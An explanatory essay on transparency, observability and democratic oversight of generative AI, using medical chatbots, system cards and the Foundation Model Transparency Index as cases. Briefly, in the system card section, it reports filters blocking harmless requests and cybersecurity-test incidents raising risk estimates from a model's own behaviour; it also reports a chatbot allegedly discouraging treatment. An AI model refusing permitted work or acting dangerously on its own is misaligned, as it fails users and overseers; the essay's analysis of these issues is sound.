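# Transparency, observability and democratic oversight of generative AI

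## How generative AI is built, who can see it, and what the three principles mean

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound, video or actions in response to a request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are familiar examples. Private companies build and run most of these systems, which people consult on matters as serious as a chest pain or a court date. Researchers and lawmakers who want the public to have some control over such systems have proposed the principles of transparency, observability and democratic oversight. The three differ in who can learn what about a system and who can get it changed as a result, so a company can meet one while failing the others. Writers often use the first two as synonyms despite this difference.

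### Layers and parts

A generative AI system has three layers. The bottom layer is the computing infrastructure, which consists of data centres full of specialised chips. The middle layer is the foundation model, a large model that a developer has trained on a large amount of data and that can serve many purposes. The top layer is the application that people see, such as a web page or an assistant inside a word processor. Ferrari (2025), in *The Governance of Generative AI*, a chapter of the collection *Governing the Digital Society*, compares the layers to a tree with the foundation model as its trunk, because a change to the model affects the layers above and below it. Different companies may own the layers. A clinic's chatbot, for example, may be a start-up's application running on OpenAI's model in Microsoft's data centre, and a patient who gets bad advice from it cannot easily tell which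 of the three companies to complain to.

The model's parts are created in roughly the following order. The developer chooses an architecture, the mathematical layout of the network. For a text model, training code then feeds the network its training data (web pages, books, licensed archives) and has it repeatedly predict the next word. After each round, the code adjusts the weights, the billions of numbers that determine the model's output, to improve its predictions. The next step is fine-tuning, further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, which enables the model to hold a conversation or handle medical questions. For Med-PaLM, an early medical model, Google used more than 200,000 sets of questions and answers and, by Ferrari's account, was open about which databases they came from. Finally, whoever deploys the model usually writes a system prompt, standing instructions that the model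 receives before the user's first word. A health chatbot's system prompt might require it to recommend a doctor when a user mentions chest pain.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell their best models as closed models, which means customers can send requests to a model but cannot obtain a copy of it. People outside the developer can therefore see very little of the model.

| Part | Developer | Business customer building on the model | User |
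|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Full view | A general description, if the developer gives one | The same description |
| Fine-tuning data | Full view of its own | Only data the customer supplied | None |
| Architecture | Full view | Broad outline at most | Broad outline at most |
| Weights | Full view | None | None |
| Code for training and output | Full view | Code for sending requests to the model | None |
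| System prompt | Full view of its own | The prompt the customer wrote | Usually hidden, though some developers publish theirs |

For every row in the table, a regulator starts out seeing only what a user sees. It sees more only if a company agrees or a law, such as the EU's AI Act, lets it demand documents or access.

Some developers release their weights for anyone to download, but this may leave access to the system's other components much as it was. Ferrari notes that models such as Meta's LLaMA tend to come with pointers to the training datasets but without technical detail on how the developer selected and processed the text. Inspecting the weights also has limits, because they are a very long list of numbers. In another chapter of the same collection, Lisanne Hummel observes that even developers find it hard to retrace how an advanced system arrived at a particular result.

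The parts also differ in how easily they can be changed. A company can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon. Fine-tuning takes new data and more computing time. Removing something from the training data generally means retraining the model, and Ferrari sees no point in editing weights by hand, since that would probably make the model worse. So a demand to fix a chatbot's medical advice may be cheap or very expensive to meet, depending on which part is causing the problem, and usually only the developer can find that out.

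### Why these systems are hard to watch

Most chatbots choose each word partly by chance, so the same question can get a careful answer one time and a careless one the next. A screenshot of a bad answer proves that it can occur, but finding out how often requires asking the question many times. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, discussed this problem in a paper on generative AI published for discussion on 18 August 2026. According to a summary in the trade publication Applied Clinical Trials (2026), generative AI devices may accept open-ended inputs and give different outputs for similar inputs. This is awkward for a regulator used to testing a device against a fixed list of functions.

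The models also change while people are studying them. Hummel describes deployment as a stage in which developers keep updating, retraining and monitoring a model. Developers can do much of this without announcing it or renaming the product. Six months after researchers test a chatbot, their results may no longer describe the version in use.

Conversations with generative AI are also private. Researchers who study social media have long collected public posts, and the City of Amsterdam has gathered listings from Airbnb's website to check whether landlords obey its rental rules. A chat, by contrast, is stored in one person's account and on the company's servers, and there are excellent reasons to keep it there when it concerns somebody's health. As a result, the company can study how people actually use the product, while outsiders have to make up questions and hope they are realistic.

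One foundation model can serve many products. The maker of a medical device may have bought its model from another firm, and Applied Clinical Trials reports that such firms vary in how transparent they are. Katten (2026), a law firm that summarised the FDA paper for its clients, points out that monitoring after a product's release may have to cover the underlying foundation model as well as the manufacturer's own model. A supplier's update could change how a device behaves even if the device maker did everything right.

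### The principles applied to a medical chatbot

Transparency is the availability of information about a system and its maker to people outside the company. For a chatbot that gives medical advice, the developer would publish what data it used for training, how doctors took part, which tests the chatbot passed and failed, and when it should send a user to hospital. OpenAI launched such a product, ChatGPT Health, in January 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) described protections for personal health data and a design informed by physicians. By July, US users could connect their medical records and Apple Health, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI has also published HealthBench, a benchmark for health AI that includes emergency cases. This information is useful, but OpenAI decided what to disclose.

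Observability is the set of lasting conditions (access, data, skills, money, legal protection) that let outsiders study how a system behaves and affects society over time. The idea comes from research on digital platforms. In *Towards platform observability*, Rieder and Hofmann (2020) wrote that transparency "nominally describes a state that may exist or not", whereas observability concerns the conditions that make observing possible. In one of their examples, German petrol stations must report their prices to a public authority in real time, and anyone can build an app using the data. Another example shows why the definition includes legal protection. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who used a browser plugin to study how advertisers targeted people on the platform. The term is not quite settled. Ferrari uses "analytical observability" mainly for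 tracing how a system's layers fit together and who controls them, while the earlier article behind that chapter, Ferrari, van Dijck and van den Bosch's *Observe, inspect, modify* (2023), calls this "industrial observability".

Two studies show how much outsiders can currently learn about medical chatbots. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 short patient cases and gave ChatGPT Health 16 variations of each, producing 960 responses. Three physicians had decided beforehand how urgent each case was. In 33 of the 64 responses to clear emergencies, the chatbot advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

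The 64 responses behind that figure came from only two clinical scenarios, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The chatbot made no such error in 128 responses to other, textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis. The test therefore shows a specific, serious weakness in cases where the danger depends on how the condition is developing, but it does not show that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies.

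In the same study, when a 27-year-old patient described thoughts of taking a lot of pills, a crisis-line banner appeared in all 16 variations. When the researchers added normal laboratory results to the same message, the banner appeared in none. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the product at a single point in time and warn that updates may change its behaviour. Their paper came out in February, five months before OpenAI's wider US launch, so it cannot show whether the weakness was still there in July.

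In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025 and counted how often the answer included an explicit warning that the model was not a medical professional. The share fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for those of 2025. The 2022 figure comes from only one model and the 2025 figure from only four, two of which gave no warnings while the other two gave them about 2% of the time. Advice to consult a doctor did not count as a warning, so the newer models' answers may have been more cautious than the 2025 figure suggests.

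Sharma and colleagues tested all the models between February and April 2025, rather than as each was released. They could compare generations because the developers still offered the old models to paying customers. If the companies had withdrawn those models, nobody outside them could have reconstructed the decline. The researchers could not say what caused it because the design changes behind it are not public. With better observation, someone would have asked the same questions every month since 2022 and had a record of each update to compare with the answers.

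### Who can demand a change

Publishing facts about a chatbot or testing it does not change the chatbot unless somebody acts on the information. Democratic oversight is the scrutiny and correction of AI systems by institutions answerable to the public, or by the public itself. People disagree about how much weight to give the institutions and how much to give the public.

Ferrari's chapter defines democratic oversight as "the active involvement of democratic institutions" in drawing up, carrying out and monitoring checks on generative AI. Its examples are regulators, parliamentary committees and scientific bodies with expertise in machine learning. These examples are useful because they are existing organisations, some of which can compel companies to act. Scientific bodies are a slightly odd inclusion, though, since voters do not choose them.

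Democratic oversight in the wider sense includes people with no official position. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* considers what people outside a firm need in order to challenge it, whether they depend on its products, are affected by them or have an interest in their use. It names three conditions: the ability to organise, a separation of powers, and access to alternative and independent information. The third is close to observability, and citizens need it before they can object to anything in particular.

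An older idea from the study of public administration helps in judging whether any of these people or bodies can hold a company to account. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist. The consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined reputation, and they must be possible even if no one imposes them. Bovens had officials and public bodies in the European Union in mind, but the definition also fits companies fairly well. It excludes transparency and public participation, which people often count as accountability. Transparency can supply a forum with information,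 but it doesn't ensure that any forum will scrutinise the actor. Public participation feeds views into a decision before it is made, while accountability comes afterwards.

By this standard, the researchers who tested ChatGPT Health were a weak forum. They could publish a judgement and perhaps embarrass OpenAI, but the company had no formal duty to answer their questions. A court is a much stronger forum. In July 2026, CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reported that a former pastor, Scott Winters, had sued the company in San Francisco. Winters alleges that the chatbot discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a life-threatening pulmonary embolism. OpenAI says its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals. Whatever the merits of the case, a court can require the company to respond and can order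 it to pay damages, but only for harm that someone says has already happened.

The FDA might one day be a forum for products like this. After it published its August paper, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the US market yet used generative AI in a regulated way, so the agency had no authorised product of this type whose terms it could enforce. It offered the public a consultation, open until 19 October 2026. A patient who responded may have influenced a future rule, which is participation in Bovens's sense, but could not use the consultation to make OpenAI explain an answer its chatbot had already given.

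## Why disclosure alone does not make a system governable

Bovens left transparency out of his definition of accountability because published information may never reach a forum that acts on it. Other critics doubt that publication even helps outsiders understand. They are questioning an old and attractive idea, which the American lawyer Louis Brandeis expressed in 1913 by comparing publicity to a disinfectant. Rieder and Hofmann describe the idea as a chain in which disclosure makes an organisation's conduct visible, visibility gives observers insight, and insight lets a regulator judge and correct that conduct. With a medical chatbot, the developer would publish test results, doctors would see that the chatbot mishandles asthma attacks, and a health authority would make the developer fix it.

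Rieder and Hofmann take the chain from Ananny and Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* (2018), which lists ten limitations of transparency as a way of holding algorithms to account. Together, these limitations affect every link in the chain.

### Where the chain breaks

Whoever discloses information chooses what to show, so disclosure does not always make things visible. Ananny and Crawford warn of strategic occlusion, which means hiding something through disclosure. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) mentions releases so large that nobody can find the items of interest. Ananny and Crawford also reject the choice between complete secrecy and complete openness. Records of a chatbot's failures may contain patients' own words, which a health inspector should read but the general public should not.

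People can also inspect a system without understanding it. Rieder and Hofmann give the example of a spam filter that learns from the messages people mark as junk. Every word in an email contributes a little to the filter's decision, so even someone who can inspect the whole filter cannot identify the reason a particular message went to the junk folder. Foundation models are far more complicated, and a doctor with a copy of the weights behind ChatGPT Health would still not know why normal laboratory results made its crisis banner disappear. After an update, a system card (a developer's published report on a model's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards) may also describe a version no longer in use.

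This part of the critique has some experimental support. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which clear, simple models did not improve people's decisions. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which charts from popular tools for explaining models often gave data scientists a false sense of security. Both experiments concerned predictive models much simpler than a chatbot, so they are suggestive at best.

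How much disclosure helps depends largely on who receives the information. Murray-Rust and colleagues borrow public administration scholar David Heald's distinction between nominal transparency, where the information is merely available, and effective transparency, where its audience can understand and use it. Kemper and Kolkman, in *Transparent to whom?* (2019), conclude that without a critical audience nobody can hold an algorithm to account.

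Smith and colleagues' survey suggests that current transparency practices suit AI builders better than users. They asked 250 users of generative AI, 94 builders and 56 policymakers how well these practices reflected their needs. They found that 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers answered "very well", but only 28% of users did. The three groups largely agreed on what transparency should achieve, chiefly accuracy and privacy, so the users' expectations were not unusual. The policymakers' figure is shaky because the researchers found most of the policymakers through personal contacts, and none of the figures measures how much respondents understood.

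The final step, from insight to control, depends on power. According to Rieder and Hofmann, Ananny and Crawford criticise transparency for neglecting power imbalances and assuming that informed individuals can look after themselves. A patient whose clinic has installed a chatbot, for example, may have no alternative. Liao and Vaughan (2023), in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, apply this criticism to language models and warn that disclosure can shift responsibility from companies to users, many of whom lack the training to understand what is disclosed. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which scores developers on their openness, similarly acknowledges that organisations often keep up bad practices unless a broad public movement or a government puts pressure on them.

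Ananny and Crawford's argument is conceptual, but *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finds similar problems in actual laws on training data. It describes a "specification gap" between a law's purpose and the information it requires. California, for example, makes developers post a high-level summary of their training datasets. A novelist can learn from a summary that the developer used books, but she would need a yes-or-no answer about her own book to find out whether it was included. Shen and colleagues also identify an enforcement gap, between what companies must disclose and anyone's ability to check it, and an impact gap, between the information and any change in what developers do.

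### Rieder and Hofmann's alternative

Rieder and Hofmann would keep transparency, but they object to the popular image of a black box that a regulator can simply open, because it leaves out the work of observing what is inside. Their article, which is about platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and Uber, organises that work around three principles.

Rieder and Hofmann judge platforms by the public interest. They ask what platforms do to cities, working conditions and elections, and whether a practice such as political micro-targeting should be allowed at all. These questions are broader than whether an algorithm treats groups fairly, which takes the platform's existence for granted. Applying their standard to a medical chatbot would mean studying whether people stop calling their doctors as well as whether the answers are correct. Rieder and Hofmann admit that "public interest" is vague, but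 see this as partly an advantage, because one standard can then fit very different platforms. A company could just as easily exploit the vagueness, so their approach depends heavily on the fair and inclusive procedures they want people to use to define the term. They also complain that companies refuse to release data and then present the lack of independent studies as evidence that their products do no harm.

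Observation must also be continuous. A platform's behaviour depends on the company's decisions and how users react to them, and not even the company fully controls or knows the outcome. A yearly audit would miss most of this. Rieder and Hofmann point to TOSBack, a project that used browser plugins and volunteers to track changes in platforms' terms of service as they happened, rather than waiting for complaints.

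For data on what platforms actually show people, they describe four sources:

- agreements that give chosen researchers access, such as Facebook's Social Science One
- permanent interfaces built for accountability, such as Facebook's public library of advertisements
- application programming interfaces (APIs), which let outside developers' software request data from a platform
- scraping, the automatic collection of whatever appears on a user's screen.

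Scraping can involve the public. Before Germany's 2017 election, 4,500 volunteers installed a browser plugin that let researchers see what Google showed the volunteers when they searched for parties and candidates. But companies can block scrapers, and they can close an API or end an agreement whenever they like, so Rieder and Hofmann want a legal right to the data.

Their third principle concerns the capacity to turn data into knowledge. They describe existing projects as ephemeral, experimental and "somewhat amateurish". They propose publicly funded centres of expertise, perhaps a European Platform Observatory, and more technical staff inside regulators. They want journalists, campaign groups and ethnographers involved as well as data scientists, because understanding what a practice means to the people engaged in it takes more than numbers.

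Such an observatory would repair much of the chain's first two links but do less for the last. It could show every month that a chatbot was telling people with asthma attacks to go home and still have no means of stopping it. Rieder and Hofmann regard observability as an instrument of regulation, so their approach depends on a regulator to act on the findings.

### Three conditions for generative AI

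Ferrari, van Dijck and van den Bosch applied the argument to generative AI in *Observe, inspect, modify*, and Ferrari's chapter develops it. They start by asking what the regulator is supposed to regulate. Ferrari compares this to Germany's law on high-frequency trading, under which regulators had to distinguish a trading algorithm from the firm and the trading platform before they could decide whether the algorithm was manipulative. A regulator of chatbots likewise has to separate the model from the application above it and the infrastructure below it.

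Ferrari argues that three conditions make a system governable, but only in combination. The first is observability. The second is inspectability, which means that an outsider can examine a named part of the system, and the third is modifiability, which means that the outsider can get the system changed as a result. Observers who notice that a chatbot's advice on asthma has got worse, but cannot inspect the data used for fine-tuning, have to guess at the cause. Inspectors who find the cause but cannot get it changed can only report it. A regulator that can order changes but cannot inspect the system may well order the wrong ones.

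The emphasis on inspection departs from Rieder and Hofmann, who doubted that access to source code and data centres would explain very much. Ferrari proposes specifying who should inspect which part, and for what purpose, instead of demanding "AI transparency" in general. There are several grades of access between fully closed and fully open models. The Utrecht researchers made a similar recommendation to the Dutch government while the EU was still drafting its AI Act. Science|Business reported in *University of Utrecht researchers advise government on generative AI* that they wanted independent researchers to have access to "clearly defined layers of information".

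Ferrari distinguishes five layers within the foundation model. The table combines the chapter's accounts of what there is to inspect and of who could change it and why.

| Layer | What an inspector would examine | Who can modify it | Reason to modify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Text, images or video | Developer, before or during initial training | Reduce bias and harmful output; enforce data protection law |
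| Fine-tuning data | Text, dialogues and labels | Company deploying the model, during fine-tuning | Control how the model is adjusted after initial training; enforce data protection law |
| Architecture | Configuration file | Developer; users, if the model can be trained further | Reduce size, training time and energy use; retrain on selected data |
| Weights | Weights file | Developer, during initial training; users who train a model from scratch | "No reason to modify" |
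| Code for training and output | Computer code | Developer; users who train a model from scratch | Control replication, retraining and output |

Ferrari also lists model cards, short standardised documents about a model, as a way to examine all five layers, but notes that researchers and politicians criticised earlier cards from OpenAI and Meta for lacking detail.

The table's column on who can modify a layer lists companies and technically capable users, but no regulator, court or parliament. Democratic modifiability therefore has to mean the power to make one of those companies or users act. The table also omits the application, because Ferrari's analysis concentrates on the foundation model. This leaves out some of the easiest remedies, such as rewriting a system prompt or making a safety filter stricter. Restoring a crisis banner, for example, might require no change to any of the five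 layers.

The power to modify a system is not democratic in itself. Ferrari gives the example of China, where regulations restrict AI-generated content without clear labels and forbid people to remove the marks. The stated grounds, which include national security and social stability, are so broad that they could be used to justify censorship. An EU labelling rule might use very similar technology for a different purpose, so the institutions that decide on a change matter as much as the technical ability to make it.

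### Which platform methods work for chatbots

Rieder and Hofmann's methods developed around largely public content, but chatbot conversations are private. In *Generative AI companies must publish transparency reports* (2023), Narayanan and Kapoor listed questions outsiders could not answer, such as how many people used chatbots for self-diagnosis and how often the answers were wrong.

Scraping loses most of its value for observing how people use generative AI, because a program can collect only the answers to the researcher's own questions. APIs have the same limitation. Twitter's API once provided a random sample of all tweets, but a language model's API gives researchers only the responses to their own requests, not other people's conversations. Both methods are still useful for testing models, as in Sharma and colleagues' count of medical warnings.

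*Caught in a Mafia Romance*, a 2026 study of Character.AI, shows how researchers can study a service that offers no research API. Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters. The researchers analysed posts on Reddit, which does offer a research API, and gathered data on popular characters from Character.AI. They justified gathering the Character.AI data partly by citing a US Department of Justice memo on "good faith security research". The Reddit posts showed what some users wanted and what went wrong for them, but people who complain in public may not be typical of those who chat in private.

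Data donation, in which users hand over their own records, transfers better to generative AI. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), researchers recruited 300 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants requested their ChatGPT histories under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives individuals a right to obtain the personal data a company holds about them, and received $5 for donating their conversations. People willing to do this are probably unusual, and those with the most sensitive medical questions have good reason to decline.

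Donated chats may also lack the information needed to explain them. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) draws on 98 donated Character.AI conversations, which do not include the settings users or the platform gave the characters. If a character responds badly to a vulnerable person, the cause could be the underlying model or an instruction somebody wrote for that character. The researchers could report only averages across many characters. Finding the cause would require inspecting the system as well as observing its conversations, which is consistent with Ferrari's argument.

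The company has the complete record of conversations, so its cooperation matters more for chatbots than it did for platforms. *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), a report by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), discusses data donation by users, transparency reports and direct sharing with researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that transparency reports would be affordable because a company needs only a small sample of conversations to estimate how often a harm occurs. For example, software could pick out medical conversations, and a doctor could then judge the answers. The public would see the resulting percentage but no private messages. No company could produce such a report for models that people run on their own computers, though Narayanan and Kapoor expect most users to prefer hosted versions.

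Rieder and Hofmann propose a sandbox in which outsiders run limited code on the company's servers and the data never leave. This approach also seems well suited to private chats. EU law will give researchers some access to ChatGPT data from January 2027, although Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, consider the status of ChatGPT's ordinary chat function unresolved.

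### Can anyone change a trained model?

Ferrari's entry for the weights, "no reason to modify", is too strong as a statement about governance, though it is sound advice against changing the numbers by hand. It is also hard to reconcile with the entry on fine-tuning, which usually works by adjusting the weights. If a regulator required OpenAI to improve how ChatGPT Health handles asthma attacks, an obvious remedy would be further training on such cases, which would normally change the weights.

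Data protection is another reason why disclosure is not enough. Ferrari wants training data to be modifiable partly so that authorities can enforce the GDPR. But if a patient gets her records deleted from a dataset after training has finished, the model stays the same, and it may have memorised parts of them. The developer could retrain the model without the records, at great expense, or try machine unlearning, a family of methods that often alter the weights to remove the influence of particular data. The patient would then find it hard to check the result. As Shen and colleagues explain, a model can memorise a passage without reproducing it, so a test in which the passage does not appear is weak evidence that it has been removed.

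Withdrawing a model is a cruder remedy, but it doesn't require anyone to work out which layer is at fault. Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in early 2023 over privacy concerns, and researchers at Stanford University took their own model, Alpaca, offline over safety concerns. A ban may give a company a strong incentive to make changes so it can return. However, all users lose access, including those the system was helping. Withdrawal achieves less when a model's weights are downloadable, because copies stay on other people's machines.

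### The case for plain transparency

A legislature can impose a duty to publish information without first funding an observatory or hiring machine learning experts. Such duties are also familiar. According to an article from Harvard's Ash Center, the United States began requiring public companies to disclose financial risks after the losses of the Depression, and later required safety ratings on new cars and nutrition labels on food. Shen and colleagues are less persuaded by the comparison with food labels, which have enforcement problems of their own.

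Disclosure duties are more enforceable than their critics sometimes allow, but mainly against companies that publish nothing. A regulator can tell within minutes whether a company has posted a required document, but checking whether the document is true is harder. Shen and colleagues note that questioning a model cannot reveal whether people consented to the use of their data, or whether the company reported its data workers' pay correctly. The regulator may first learn of a false statement when a worker or supplier who knows better complains.

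The best argument for disclosure is that the other conditions depend on it. Nobody can ask to inspect a dataset without knowing it exists, and a researcher who knows when a model changed can interpret a change in its answers much better. Despite their criticism, Shen and colleagues call disclosure a necessary first step in protecting personal information.

Disclosure can have an effect even when few people read what is disclosed. Rieder and Hofmann cite research showing that transparency practices change the organisations subject to them. For example, a developer that must publish how its chatbot responds to suicidal users will first have to find out. But the change may be cosmetic, and Rieder and Hofmann list bureaucracy and "window dressing" among the common side effects.

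Critics and defenders of transparency disagree mainly about what happens after a disclosure law passes. Defenders expect the published facts to prompt further questions and stronger rules. Rieder and Hofmann cite the sociologist Amitai Etzioni's warning that business groups and conservative politicians can use transparency to fend off regulation they dislike. A law could guard against this by naming a body that must read the disclosures and may demand the evidence behind them. Such a law would cost more than requiring publication alone, but far less than continuously observing every system.

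## What developers publish and how their openness is scored

Most of what outsiders know about a generative AI system comes from documents its developer wrote. Researchers proposed the earliest formats for these documents, hoping companies would adopt them as good practice. Legal duties to publish came later. A group at Stanford University now scores how much the leading companies disclose.

### Four kinds of document

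Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, taking the idea from electronics, where components come with a sheet listing their characteristics. A dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and what others should use it for. A reader could learn from a good datasheet on doctor-patient conversations whether the patients consented and which age groups are missing. But a datasheet covers only one dataset, and a foundation model learns from many, which the developer filters and mixes in proportions that affect the result. Even a complete set of datasheets might therefore not reveal what the model learned from.

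Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019. A model card states a model's intended uses, the data and measures its developer used to test it, its results for different groups of people, and its known limitations. The format works well for a model with one job, such as detecting faces in photographs. A chatbot has no fixed list of uses, so its card tends to be vaguer. Smith and colleagues cite an audit of more than 32,000 model cards that found the information uneven and often missing. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that many large companies also publish a model card or technical report that omits basic facts such as the model's size.

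System cards are much longer and focus on the tests a developer ran before release. They can also cover the safeguards around a model, such as filters that block dangerous requests.

Some developers publish rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. These rules give people a standard for judging an answer. For example, if the rules require a chatbot to send users with chest pain to hospital, a user with chest pain who is told to rest can recognise the answer as a failure. However, the rules do not show how often the model follows them, and they may not include a particular product's system prompt.

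### A system card from September 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is a recent example. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks some tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while only vetted people and organisations get direct access to the less restricted Mythos.

Much of the card's summary concerns danger. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It did not think the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one, but was somewhat uncertain about this. It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from the model's own behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. It reported that Fable's filters still block some harmless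 requests and that the model's results on standard safety tests were mixed compared with its predecessor's. METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models, reached findings consistent with Anthropic's on one risk, the automation of AI research.

This is much more candid than advertising, but Anthropic chose the tests, set the thresholds and wrote the conclusions. It ran its standard safety tests on Mythos, although most people use Fable, so the results only approximate an ordinary user's experience.

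The card was also current for just ten weeks, until Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version, with a new system card, on 9 November. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the new card section by section in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, including its sections on training, weapons, cybersecurity and the model's own welfare. In one heading, he accused Anthropic of gaslighting its readers about a risk from autonomous models. Whether or not he was right, publishing a card lets critics see a developer's judgements and dispute them.

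The Stanford group's scores for Claude 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, suggest that this style of disclosure tends to reveal much more about the risks a developer sees in a model than about the data and computing power used to build it. The scores cover everything Anthropic had made public, including its system card. Anthropic received full marks for its behaviour rules and acceptable use policy, and 80% for its account of the model's safeguards, but zero for the properties of its training data and for the computing power it used.

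### How the Index works

The scores come from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) and colleagues at other universities started in 2023. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues first wrote 100 indicators, questions that a company either satisfies or does not, and asked outside experts to review them. The indicators fall into three domains:

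- 34 "upstream" indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour, computing power and energy.
- 30 "model" indicators cover the model itself, including its design, abilities, risks and release.
- 36 "downstream" indicators cover what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model and how the developer deals with misuse.

The team then asked 23 companies to report on their flagship models, and seven agreed. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company replied that it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said it was too busy.

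The researchers thought six of the companies without reports, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, were too important to leave out, so they searched these companies' websites, papers and regulatory filings themselves. They also used an AI agent to search. On average, the agent found extra information on 13 indicators per company and missed information the researchers had found on eight. Some of what it returned was irrelevant, so the researchers checked everything it produced.

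Two researchers independently scored all 13 companies on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then saw its draft scores and had a week to make an initial response, which often led to further emails and meetings. These exchanges raised scores by 9.7 points on average, and AI21 Labs gained 19.

A company's total score is the number of indicators it satisfies, so publishing an organisation chart counts as much as publishing the results of risk tests.

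### One indicator, two companies

To earn the point for the first indicator, a company must state which of seven methods it uses to acquire training data: taking existing public datasets, crawling the web, using data from its own products, licensing data, having people create or label data, generating data with models, or something else.

Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* quotes OpenAI's answer for its o3 model. OpenAI mentioned "diverse datasets", including public information from the internet, information obtained through partners, and information that users, human trainers and researchers "provide or generate". The scorers gave the answer 0 because it left the exact methods unclear. It points to several of the seven methods, but the word "including" leaves the list open, so a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI also trained the model on text generated by other models.

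In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM listed four methods of obtaining data: existing public datasets, web crawling, licensed data and synthetic data from models. This answer, which scored 1, is useful because it also shows which methods IBM did not use.

### The 2025 results

The average score was 40.69 out of 100.

| Company | 2025 score | Change from 2024 | Who prepared the first report |
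|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Down by less than 10 | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | Index team |
| Google | 41 | −6 | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New | Index team |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | New | Index team |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | Index team |
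| Midjourney | 14 | New | Index team |
| xAI | 14 | New | Index team |

Companies disclosed least about the data and computing used to build their models, and about the models' usage and impact. On average they satisfied 15% of the indicators on the properties of training data, 25% of those on usage, 26% on computing and 29% on impact, compared with 69% on acceptable-use policies. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key facts about the environmental effects of building their models. No company gave detailed figures for how much people used its flagship model, although Anthropic had published an analysis of a million conversations.

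Twelve companies published results from tests of their models' abilities, but none adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with its training data. A chatbot that does well in a medical exam may have seen the questions in training. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at release.

The three highest scorers sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that such customers demand more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build on it. A hospital can insist on seeing documents before it signs a contract, but a person using a free chatbot has no such bargaining power. However, Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses and scored only 39.

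Releasing a model's weights did not guarantee openness about anything else. The five companies with downloadable flagship models scored higher on average than the other eight, but because of IBM and AI21 Labs. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta averaged about 30. A year later, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also found that none of 16 notable open releases came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that released its weights, data and training code, so full release is possible, at least for a publicly funded developer.

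### Did companies really become more secretive?

The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Much of the sharp fall in 2025 comes from changes in which developers the team scored and what it scored them on.

Four of the 13 companies were new, and they averaged only 21.5. The nine companies that the team scored in both years fell by five or six points on average, rather than 17. Among those nine, IBM rose by 31 points, while the other eight fell by about ten on average.

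The indicators had also changed. Only nine stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team derived the other 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging old ones. Many became harder. In earlier years a company could earn a point for describing its model's abilities in general terms, such as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. Some changes made the test easier. For example, companies had to disclose only the five largest data sources instead of all of them.

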